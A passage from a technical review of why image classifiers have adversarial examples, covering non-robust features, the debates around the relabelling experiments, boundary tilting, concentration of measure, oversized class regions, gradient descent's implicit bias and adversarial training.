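Some increase in distance was inevitable, since a network that labels the copy correctly must have its boundary beyond the copy. A larger distance in that direction doesn't guarantee a larger margin, because standard CIFAR-10 networks have nearby boundary points in dozens of other directions. The experiment mainly shows that individual training examples help determine where the boundary lies near them.

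### Useful features that small changes can reverse

Experiments that change the training data act on broad groups of directions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) whether adversarial perturbations carry information about the classes.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning the average of y·f(x) is at least some positive ρ. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker changes each input, within a set limit, to make y·f as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

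For a linear feature with weights w, a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε lowers y·f by at most ε‖w‖₂. The feature therefore stays useful as long as ε is below ρ/‖w‖₂. A linear classifier's margin is the same kind of ratio, with the score gap in place of the average usefulness ρ.

Training a network only for accuracy does not penalise it for using non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues show this mathematically for two classes with Gaussian distributions. Suppose the classes are centred at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the standard deviation is 1 along the first axis and 0.05 along the second. The most accurate rule divides each coordinate of the centre by the variance on that axis, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It is right 98.7% of the time, but an example at a class's centre is only 0.125 from the boundary. A rule that uses only the first axis is right 84.1% of the time, but the same example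 is at a distance of 1 from its boundary.

### Training sets built from a network's features

Nobody can list the features of real photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to pick them out. To build a "robust" training set, they took an adversarially trained network and did the following for every training picture:

1. Start from a different training picture, chosen at random.
2. Change its pixels by gradient descent until the network's last hidden layer responds almost as it does to the target picture.
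3. Give the result the target picture's label.

The starting picture is unrelated to the label, so the only useful features in the final picture should be those the robust network responds to. A "non-robust" set was built the same way with a standard network. Most of its pictures still look like their starting pictures, so their labels seem wrong.

They then trained new networks on each set in the standard way and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. The last two columns give accuracy under attack at two ℓ2 distances.

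| Training | Clean accuracy | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ordinary pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Standard training on the robust set produced a partly robust network, so standard training does not always put the boundary right next to the data. The result was similar when the new network had a different architecture, so the pictures probably do not just encode the first network's weights.

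The new network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. At a distance of 0.25, Ilyas and colleagues report robust accuracies of 77.3% on the robust training pictures, 62.5% on new pictures built the same way, and 48.3% on ordinary test pictures. Some of the robustness is therefore lost on new pictures, and more is lost on real pictures because they differ from the built ones.

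### Learning from labels that look wrong

The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" uses ordinary adversarial perturbations. Each CIFAR-10 training picture was perturbed by an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5 until a standard network assigned it to a chosen class, and was then labelled with that class. In one version the class was chosen at random. In the other it was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". To a person, nearly all the labels in the random version and all of them in the shifted version are wrong.

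A new network trained on the random version classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and one trained on the shifted version classified 43.7% correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The shifted version gives stronger evidence because every training picture labelled "deer" plainly shows a cat. A network that learned from visible content would call test cats "deer" and score close to 0%. To recognise real deer, it has to learn patterns from the perturbations. The test pictures are unperturbed, so real deer must have those patterns naturally. The experiment therefore supports the claim that directions with small margins carry real information.

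Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, compare this with the case where the perturbations only exploit a quirk of the first network. The second network would then learn that quirk, which would not help it classify new pictures.

A control used perturbations from an adversarially trained network. The last column gives accuracy when the test labels are shifted the same way as the training labels.

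| Source of the perturbations | Random version | Shifted version | Shifted version, shifted test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained network | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the perturbations came from the robust network, the new network learned mostly from visible content and repeated the wrong labels. The perturbations therefore have to come from a network that uses non-robust features, and being the same size is not enough.

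Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test pictures. Networks trained on the random version reached 55% accuracy, and those trained on the shifted version reached 44%. The results therefore probably don't depend on peculiarities of the original test set.

These features would also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a shifted set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations more often fooled the architectures that learned more from this set.

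### Leakage, copying and perturbations that teach nothing

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the random version. Random labels start out unrelated to the visible content, so a perturbation that pushes visible features even slightly towards the new class creates a weak but usable correlation. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 23.5% after training on the random version and 6.8% after training on the shifted one. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Leakage therefore explains at least a quarter of the accuracy above chance in the random version, and none that Goh could detect in the shifted version.

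Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, used it to relabel the training pictures, and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace argues that the new network partly copies the old one, which is called distillation, and that the relabelling experiment is a special case of distillation.

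Engstrom and colleagues reply that they, too, claim that useful features are copied from one network to another. They add that the misclassified images Wallace used may contain visible evidence for the wrong labels. For example, a horse on a green background that the first network labels "frog" can teach the second network that frogs often appear on green. The shifted version removes most such evidence because each label depends only on the true class.

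Wallace's other experiment is harder to explain in this way. A network trained on MNIST digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on those pictures and labels classified 91.0% of real MNIST digits correctly. A new network can therefore learn much of what a trained network does from its labels, even when the pictures show something else. The relabelling experiment still shows that the perturbations carry information useful for classifying new pictures, but Wallace's result makes it weaker evidence that this information exists in the photographs independently of the network that made the perturbations.

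In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that fool a network but give another network nothing useful to learn from. The attack lowers the target network's loss for the wrong class while also lowering the average loss of ten other networks for the correct class, so it mostly exploits weaknesses that the other networks don't share. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both ordinary perturbations and these new ones.

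| Perturbations | Also fool a new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, ordinary | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2, Nakkiran's | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| ℓ∞, ordinary | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| ℓ∞, Nakkiran's | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the target network in about 99% of cases, so a standard network also has nearby errors that have little to do with useful features. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They add that networks learned nothing from the perturbations that failed to transfer, as their account of transfer predicts. The result also counts against the idea that the new network simply copies the old one, because it did not learn to classify ordinary pictures as the old one did, even though the old network's outputs matched nearly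 all the new labels.

Engstrom and colleagues found that their networks scored higher on the true labels than on the shifted ones. They argue from this that networks can rely more on non-robust features than on visible ones. Nakkiran got the opposite result with ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations, so this does not hold in general.

Nakkiran also made a dataset with no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white with slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9 on this data. When a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped almost all its test predictions. The network was still robust after one epoch, before it had fitted those labels. Small margins can therefore arise even when the data has no fragile features.

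### Features under other training methods

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful beyond ordinary training with labels. They applied three self-supervised methods, which learn from pictures without labels (for example, by filling in hidden patches), to the robust and non-robust sets. They trained a linear classifier on what each method had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy when the method learned from ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all methods was 0.79 for the robust set and 0.31 for the non-robust set. On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust set scored 0.65 with labels but 0.07 with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar responses to altered copies of the same picture.

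Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method, but their comparison puts the non-robust set at a disadvantage. Each image in that set looks mostly like the image it was made from, which is unrelated to its label. Little in training without labels would lead a model to preserve the faint pattern added to that image. A low score therefore doesn't show that the pattern is useless for classification.

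Their transfer results are stronger evidence. Perturbations transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. The directions in which a boundary is close must therefore depend on what the network is trained to do as well as on the images.

Li and colleagues also retested the robust set with AutoAttack. At an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, a network trained on that set in the standard way kept 18.9% accuracy, not far below the 21.9% in the original paper. At an ℓ∞ distance of 4/255, one such network kept only 12.4%. Selecting robust features through the data improves robustness, but it doesn't replace adversarial training.

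Three papers from 2026 extend the debate. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* applies the relabelling test to five sets of medical images. It uses random target classes, so Goh's objection about leakage applies. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" like Nakkiran's. *Natural Jammers* identifies unaltered test photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones. It argues that non-robust features mislead the standard networks there, which can happen because a feature that helps on average may still point to the wrong class on a particular picture.

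### What the data can and cannot explain

Changing the training data moved the boundary in predictable directions, so the data are a cause of small margins. The experiments do not show how much the data contribute. In the artificial dataset with two useful directions, training produced a boundary ten times closer to the examples than necessary, and training on the black and white pictures produced a fragile network even though the pictures contained no fragile feature.

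These experiments also leave open whether the shortest perturbations carry information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues allowed perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.5, and Nakkiran allowed up to 2.5, while the median margin that Paiton and colleagues estimated for a standard CIFAR-10 network was a little over 0.1. Both experiments also used attacks that keep making the wrong class more likely after the label has changed, which may add patterns that the shortest perturbation lacks. Repeating the shifted-label experiment with a minimum-norm attack would test the nearest boundary point directly.

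## Rival explanations of why the boundary is close

The training data partly explain why the boundary is close. Researchers have also looked for causes in the shape of the network's function, the number of pixels, the size of the class regions and the training algorithm. These explanations predict different results from attacks and measurements, so experiments can partly separate them.

### Rare pockets

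Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples form low-probability "pockets", which would explain how a network can label new pictures so well and still be wrong right next to nearly all of them. They compared these examples to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line even though a number drawn at random is practically never rational.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) use the analogy to construct a classifier that labels every irrational number by its sign and every rational number by the opposite sign. It would pass any random test, but its margin would be zero everywhere. They object that no known training mechanism produces such a strange rule.

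If adversarial examples were isolated spots, a slightly longer step in the same direction should restore the right label. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by perturbing an image of a handwritten 4 along one fixed direction and recording all ten logits. The logits changed almost linearly with step length, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range. The fifty-dimensional subspaces that Paiton and colleagues found around CIFAR-10 pictures also do not resemble isolated spots.

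Pockets of misclassified inputs peculiar to one network would not explain why different classifiers make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Pockets and a flat boundary explain equally well why random noise rarely changes the label.

### Near-linearity

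Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead that deep networks have the same weakness as the linear cat classifier, in which many tiny pixel changes add up. Designers choose units such as ReLUs because they behave almost linearly, which makes them easy to train.

The main evidence is that a single step along the gradient's signs fools deep networks. A step of 0.1 on preprocessed CIFAR-10 pictures made a convolutional network mislabel 87% of them. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a radial basis function network, a very non-linear model that responds strongly only near certain fixed points. It mislabeled 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a deep network.

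Tanay and Griffin found the argument about pixel counts incomplete. The effect of the perturbation grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score, if the weights and pixel values stay similar. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, added slight noise and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Both classifiers had a 2.7% error rate. Fooling them on 99% of digits took an ℓ2 distance of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both distances amount to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the changes needed to fool the classifier were no harder to see with fifty times as many pixels.

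They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each picture has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier puts equal weight on every pixel in the right half and none on the left half. An attacker has to turn 5,000 black pixels mid-grey to reach the boundary, which is an ℓ2 distance of about 35. Linearity alone therefore does not put the boundary close to the data.

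Deep networks are also less linear than the linearity argument suggests. Iterative attacks, which recompute the gradient after every small step, succeed at shorter distances than single-step attacks. If the networks were that linear, recomputing the gradient would not help.

### A boundary tilted along directions in which the data hardly vary

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the observation that photographs fill only a thin sheet of the input space. The boundary must cross this sheet between the classes, but it can do so at almost any angle without losing accuracy on the data. Suppose one class sits at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0), and the second coordinate never varies. A vertical boundary through the origin is at distance 1 from both classes. Tilting it by 89 degrees about the origin changes no labels but reduces that distance to 0.017.

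Tilting the boundary changes few labels even if the second value varies slightly. In Tanay and Griffin's example, the data are normally distributed, with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes 0.2% of the labels and makes distances to the boundary about six times shorter.

Overfitting might tilt the boundary, since directions of low variance can help separate the last few hard-to-classify examples. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their black-and-white pictures with noise. A support vector machine allowed to misclassify some examples kept its weights within 3 degrees of the ideal direction. A support vector machine forced to classify every training picture correctly tilted by 87 degrees, and the perturbations that made it misclassify pictures were barely visible and looked like random noise.

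On the real 3s and 7s, they varied the strength of regularisation, the penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. The angle between the weights and the line joining the two class averages rose from 4 degrees under the strongest regularisation to 83 degrees under the weakest. If the boundary passes midway between the averages, each average is about eight times closer to it at 83 degrees than at 4. Preprocessing had a more extreme effect. After a standard step that gives every direction the same variance, the classifier had an error rate of only 1.5%, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ could flip its label.

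Tanay and Griffin only hypothesize that their explanation extends to deep networks, and the evidence is mixed. Nakkiran's experiment closely matches the hypothesis, since a deep network trained on black and white images with 10% wrong labels was robust until it had fitted the wrong labels. However, Mickisch and colleagues saw margins shrink while test error was still falling, so overfitting cannot be the whole cause.

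The directions in which the boundary is close also only partly fit the tilting explanation. Photographs vary much more in broad patterns than in fine ones, so a tilted boundary should be closest along the fine ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the boundary along fine patterns was fairly close on CIFAR-10 but far away on MNIST and ImageNet.

A boundary can also tilt because tilting improves accuracy. In the Gaussian example of non-robust features, the most accurate rule puts 40 times as much weight on the direction with less variance. This kind of tilt, which Tanay and Griffin distinguish from overfitting, links their geometric explanation to the one based on features.

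### High dimension and concentration of measure

In a space with many dimensions, nearly all the volume lies close to any set that fills half of it, a property called concentration of measure. For example, all possible CIFAR-10-sized pictures form a cube with 3,072 dimensions, one for each value between 0 and 1. A cut at an average brightness of 0.5 divides this cube in half. For a picture of random values, the distance to the cut has a standard deviation of 0.29, however many pixels the picture has. More than 99.9% of the cube therefore lies within a distance of 1 from the cut, although the cube's diagonal is 55.4.

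Isoperimetric inequalities show that no other shape of cut escapes this effect. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use one to derive a limit that applies to every classifier. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and draw a random picture from that class. The probability that the picture is misclassified or lies within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different label is at least

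1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube, and an even spread over the whole cube has a density of 1. The published theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, correct from the proof.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. That case is a little artificial, because a class spread evenly over the cube would be misclassified at least half the time. If two classes divide the cube equally, U = 2 and the probability is at least 98.6%.

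The number of pixels does not appear in the formula. A distance of 1 is 1.8% of the cube's diagonal for a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.26% for a 224-by-224 colour picture, so the guaranteed perturbation becomes less visible as pictures grow. Shafahi and colleagues nevertheless argue that the distribution of the data, rather than the dimension, is the main cause of fragility. For example, if every pixel of a picture becomes a b-by-b block of identical pixels, a classifier can average each block and label the result as before. Its ℓ2 margins are b times as long, but the change per pixel needed to cross the boundary stays the same.

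### Why the bound becomes empty for photographs

The bound depends heavily on U. If a class occupies a share V of the cube, its highest density is at least 1/V. If the pictures in a class use only half of each value's range, V is 0.5 to the power of 3,072, or about 10⁻⁹²⁵. The formula then gives a negative probability, which is uninformative, until ε reaches about 26, nearly half the diagonal of the cube.

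Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in an exponentially small set. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class localized. The proof uses the fact that inputs classified robustly are at least ε from the boundary, so they lie in what remains of their class region after a layer of thickness ε is removed. In n dimensions, with all inputs inside a ball of radius 1, the remainder has at most exp(−nε) of the region's volume.

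Localization alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, since two classes could occupy the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues show that a robust classifier exists if the sets are also far enough apart. In their example, one class lies within 0.1 of a point on a high-dimensional sphere, with most of its density concentrated near that point, and the other is spread evenly over the rest. The density of the first class has no upper limit, so the corresponding bound for spheres is vacuous. A flat boundary separates the two classes robustly. People recognise pictures despite small perturbations, which suggests that real photographs are localized too.

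### Higher resolution, more localized classes, easier attacks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this on three image datasets: vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed), dishes in 30 classes (Food-30), and AI-generated images classified by which of ten generators made them (ResynthDB). They shrank the same high-resolution originals to several sizes, so the content stayed the same while the number of pixels changed.

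To measure localization, they fitted a box around all pictures of a class, with its sides along the directions in which the pictures vary most and least. They wrote the box's volume as exp(−λn), where n is the number of dimensions, so a larger λ means a more localized class. Fitting the box requires more than n pictures, so they made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals.

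The average λ rose with resolution in all three collections. Between 32 by 32 and 96 by 96 pixels, it went from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. The theory assumes the opposite, that classes stay spread out as the dimension grows.

Part of this rise is probably an artefact. At 96 by 96 pixels, there are 27,648 directions and only slightly more pictures than that, so the narrowest sides of the box look shorter than they are. If the pictures were independent, normally distributed samples, this would add about 0.4 to λ at the largest size and almost nothing at the smallest. But they are altered copies of a few hundred originals, which makes them far from independent, so the true effect could be larger.

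The conclusion about the bound does not depend on the rise. With a λ of 0.80, the formula gives no information until the root-mean-square change reaches half of each value's range, which is too large to count as a small perturbation.

They then trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four designs, four types of training or defence, four resolutions and the three collections. They attacked each network with a version of projected gradient descent tuned to find short perturbations, and recorded the mean squared change that was enough to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The table shows the most robust network at each resolution, with root-mean-square changes in grey levels. The ℓ2 distances follow from the mean squared change and the number of values.

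| Collection | Change per value, 64 pixels wide | Change per value, 400 wide | ℓ2 distance, 64 wide | ℓ2 distance, 400 wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The required perturbation, measured by mean squared change as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do, shrank by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and over 20 on ResynthDB. Attacks became easier in the sense that each pixel had to change less. But the total ℓ2 distance, which defines the margin, grew, so these networks' boundaries were slightly farther away.

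The change per pixel is the better guide to what a person would notice, and it can be compared with the theories. When image width increases from 64 to 400 pixels, the number of pixels grows 39-fold. If resolution made no difference, as in Tanay and Griffin's test with enlarged digits, the change per pixel would stay the same. If the ℓ2 distance stayed constant, as in Shafahi and colleagues' formula with a fixed U, the change per pixel would fall by a factor of 6.25. It actually fell by a factor of 2.4 for Food-30, 3.9 for VegSeed and 4.7 for ResynthDB, all between these two predictions.

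Some undefended networks did worse. For a standard ResNet-50 on ResynthDB, the change per value fell by a factor of more than 11, and even the ℓ2 distance fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

Larger pictures also contain fine patterns that smaller copies lose. A network can learn to use these patterns, which could explain the trend without high-dimensional geometry. The effect was strongest on ResynthDB, where the task is to recognise faint traces left by image generators. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dependence on weak cues may amplify the effect there, but they leave open whether geometry, data or network design is the main cause. Enlarging the small pictures to 400 pixels by interpolation and retraining the network would help separate the effect of detail from that of pixel count, because interpolation adds pixels without adding detail.

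Network design can produce small margins without any training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth have adversarial examples when their weights are random. The proof applies concentration of measure to rotations of the space rather than to the distribution of images, so it holds even when classes are localized. The result is consistent with the small margins that Mickisch and colleagues measured before training, but it covers only random weights and so does not explain why margins are small in trained networks.

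### Oversized class regions

The resolution study also included targeted attacks. Averaged over target classes, they needed a mean squared change 2.2 to 3.9 times as large as untargeted attacks did, or only 1.5 to 2 times the distance. Almost every class therefore seems to be close to almost every picture.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that the boundary is close because networks assign far too much of the input space to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which it gives that class a probability above 0.9. If the manifold for "cat" fills nearly the whole space, a picture of a dog cannot be far from it.

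Goodfellow and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2014. They fed Gaussian noise to a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, and for 93.4% of the samples it gave some class a probability above one half. They could also make the network predict a class of their choice by changing the noise with one gradient step. This worked 75% of the time on average, ranging from 25% for "airplane" to 100% for "frog" and "truck".

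To explore a region, Salvatore and colleagues start from a picture whose pixel values are all random. They repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the probability of the chosen class, clip the values to the valid range, and stop as soon as the probability exceeds 0.9. They repeat this about a million times and measure how many directions the resulting samples spread over, using the participation ratio:

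(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances).

The variances are those along the samples' principal directions. Samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others have a ratio of 10.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs.

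A simplified model shows how the dimension of a class region could affect a point's distance from it. If the region is an ellipsoid placed at random in the space, the typical distance from a random point falls from about 22 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 7 when it has all 3,072. The model captures the trend but greatly overestimates real margins, since Paiton and colleagues measured a median of a little over 0.1.

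Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them trained for robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, and the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250. The lowest-dimensional regions were also the farthest from random noise, at a squared distance of about 600, while the highest-dimensional ones were at a distance close to zero. The trends are clear in their plots, though they report no correlation coefficients. For a few classes on the most robust networks, the samples looked like recognisable horses, dogs or deer instead of noise.

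### Does starting from noise inflate the dimension?

The dimension of 3,060 may largely reflect the random noise the search starts from. A million images of random noise, with no search, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size, almost exactly the values for the standard networks. On these networks the search stops after a tiny change, so the samples are still essentially the starting noise.

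This finding means that the "cat" region passes close to nearly every random picture, but it does not show how much volume the region has. A region made of a million specks, one beside each starting point, would give the same ratio.

A large participation ratio can also occur with a large margin. Tanay and Griffin's classifier of half-black and half-white pictures has a boundary 35 away from every real example. Random noise has about half brightness on average and lies right beside that boundary, so a small shift in brightness makes the classifier confidently label it "white". Samples made this way would have a participation ratio of nearly 10,000 out of 10,000. Salvatore and colleagues' claim that robustness requires low-dimensional regions therefore cannot hold for all data, though it may hold for photographs.

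The method itself also creates part of the link between dimension and distance. The ratio stays high after a short search, which leaves the noise intact, but falls as longer searches add changes that many samples share. If the search added changes with an average squared length of 250, spread over 100 shared directions, the ratio would drop from 3,063 to about 370 even though every sample still contained all of its original noise.

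The threshold of 0.9 also affects networks differently. Standard networks often give real test pictures a probability of 95% or more, while robust ones typically give them 60% to 70%. A robust network's region therefore leaves out many real pictures, and the search has to go farther. Multiplying the logits by a constant greater than 1 would enlarge the region without moving the decision boundary.

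Salvatore and colleagues also ran the search from real pictures. The distances to the "truck" region were slightly shorter than from noise, and the two sets of distances were closely related across networks. This supports their use of noise to compare distances. But they report no dimensions for these samples, so their main dimension estimate remains unchecked near real data.

Even a sound correlation would not show that large regions cause small margins. Adversarial training could change both, for example by making the network respond to broader patterns. To test for causation, researchers could shrink the regions by some other means and then measure the margins. Goodfellow and colleagues did part of this when they trained a network until it no longer gave confident labels to Gaussian noise. One gradient step on the noise still produced confident mistakes, so the training had moved the region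 only slightly away from the noise.

### What gradient descent prefers

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data but have very different margins. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. It favours some of these settings over others even though nobody programs it to, and researchers call this its implicit bias.

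For many ReLU networks, theorists have described this bias in the limit of infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the weights keep growing, and their direction approaches a candidate solution to this problem:

minimise the sum of squared weights, subject to a score gap of at least 1 on every training example.

The candidate solution satisfies the usual conditions for a minimum but may not be the best solution overall. This is often called maximising the margin, though it measures the score gap relative to the size of the weights, not to distances between pictures. The two measures agree for a linear classifier but can differ for a deeper network.

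In one example, the data form K groups, each at a distance R from the origin along its own axis, with half of the groups in each class. One network adds the input's coordinates along the first class's axes in one unit and those along the second class's axes in another, then subtracts the second sum from the first. Small shifts along all the axes can add up, so the boundary is only R/√K away. A second network has a separate unit for each group, which responds only when the input is beyond R/2 on that group's axis. Small shifts along the other axes then have no effect, and the boundary is R/2 away.

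With 100 groups, the second network's margin is five times as large as the first's. But its sum of squared weights grows in proportion to K, while the first network's grows only in proportion to √K. A preference for small weights therefore favors the first network, which is the fragile one. This comparison does not prove which of the two networks would result from training.

*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites two 2023 papers, one by Frei, Vardi and colleagues and the other by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi. Both prove that, in particular settings, gradient flow can lead to solutions whose distance to the boundary is smaller than the best available.

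The second paper concerns data that lie in a low-dimensional subspace, where a deep network's boundary can tilt for a separate reason. Each gradient step changes a first-layer unit's weights by a combination of training examples, so without a penalty on the weights, the part perpendicular to all the examples keeps its random starting value. The support vector machines in Tanay and Griffin's experiments, by contrast, never tilted along directions in which the data had no variance.

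The bias depends on the network's design, so the result for ordinary ReLU networks does not hold for gradient descent in general. Smorodinsky and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds robust solutions on clustered data if the network's units raise their output to a power.

Smorodinsky and colleagues ask how quickly training reaches the largest margin when the bias does favor it. They study a minimal case with two ReLU units and two training examples, at −1 and 1. The boundary with the largest margin is at 0, where the margin is 1. They prove that gradient descent with a small fixed step size approaches this boundary from almost every starting point that already classifies both examples correctly, but that the remaining gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

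The reason is visible in the formula for the boundary's position:

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the units' weights and b₁ and b₂ are their constants. The numerator settles at a value that depends on the random starting weights. The denominator keeps growing, but only like the logarithm of the number of steps. In about 10% of the successful runs, the numerator settles at 1 or more. Bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the best position then requires a denominator of 100, which would take around 10⁴³ steps.

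This slowness does not explain why real margins are so small. After a million steps with typical starting weights and a step size of 0.05, the boundary in this example would be about 0.03 from its best position, leaving 97% of the largest possible margin. In the artificial dataset with two useful directions, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found a boundary ten times closer than necessary. Slow progress at the rate in this example could not cause a gap that large, though a bias towards the wrong solution could.

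The theory also implies that margins eventually improve with longer training. Mickisch and colleagues saw the average margin decline through the late epochs, so their networks may have been far from the stage the theorems describe.

### Which explanations can hold together

The explanation that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets conflicts with the long stretches of wrong labels along a single direction, the transfer of adversarial examples between networks, and the measured adversarial subspaces. Linear classifiers with 10,000 inputs can have wide margins, so neither linearity with many pixels nor high-dimensional class regions is sufficient to cause small margins. Concentration of measure is mathematically correct, but it cannot be used to show that small margins are inevitable for photographs, because photographs do not meet its assumptions.

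Most of the remaining explanations are compatible because they describe different parts of the same process. Tilting describes where the boundary lies relative to the data. Non-robust features, overfitting and gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions may explain why it lies there, and all three can affect the same network. A locally flat boundary is consistent with any of these explanations, and it explains why following the gradient reaches the boundary so easily.

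Large class regions are also consistent with all of these accounts. If a network has learned to respond to faint patterns and ignores whether the rest of the input looks like a photograph, adding the right pattern to almost any input will change its label. The large regions and small margins would then share a cause, and neither would cause the other.

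## What training for robustness does to the margins

Ordinary training rewards a network only for labelling the training pictures themselves correctly. Adversarial training instead makes the network classify the slightly altered version of each picture that it handles worst, which moves the decision boundary farther from the pictures. In Paiton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 measurements, the median margin was several times as large for an adversarially trained network as for a standard one.

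### Training against an attack

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum. With θ for the network's weights, and x and y for a training picture and its label, the problem is

min over θ of the average over all (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The inner maximum is the fixed-budget attack problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack returns. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between the two:

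1. Take a small batch of training pictures.
2. Attack each picture with projected gradient descent, using the current weights.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed pictures, with their correct labels.
4. Move the weights a small step against this gradient, discard the perturbations and take the next batch.

The attack has to start again at each training step because the weights have changed. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used seven attack steps per picture on CIFAR-10, so each training step took about eight forward and backward passes instead of one.

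### Enlarging margins directly, and flattening the loss

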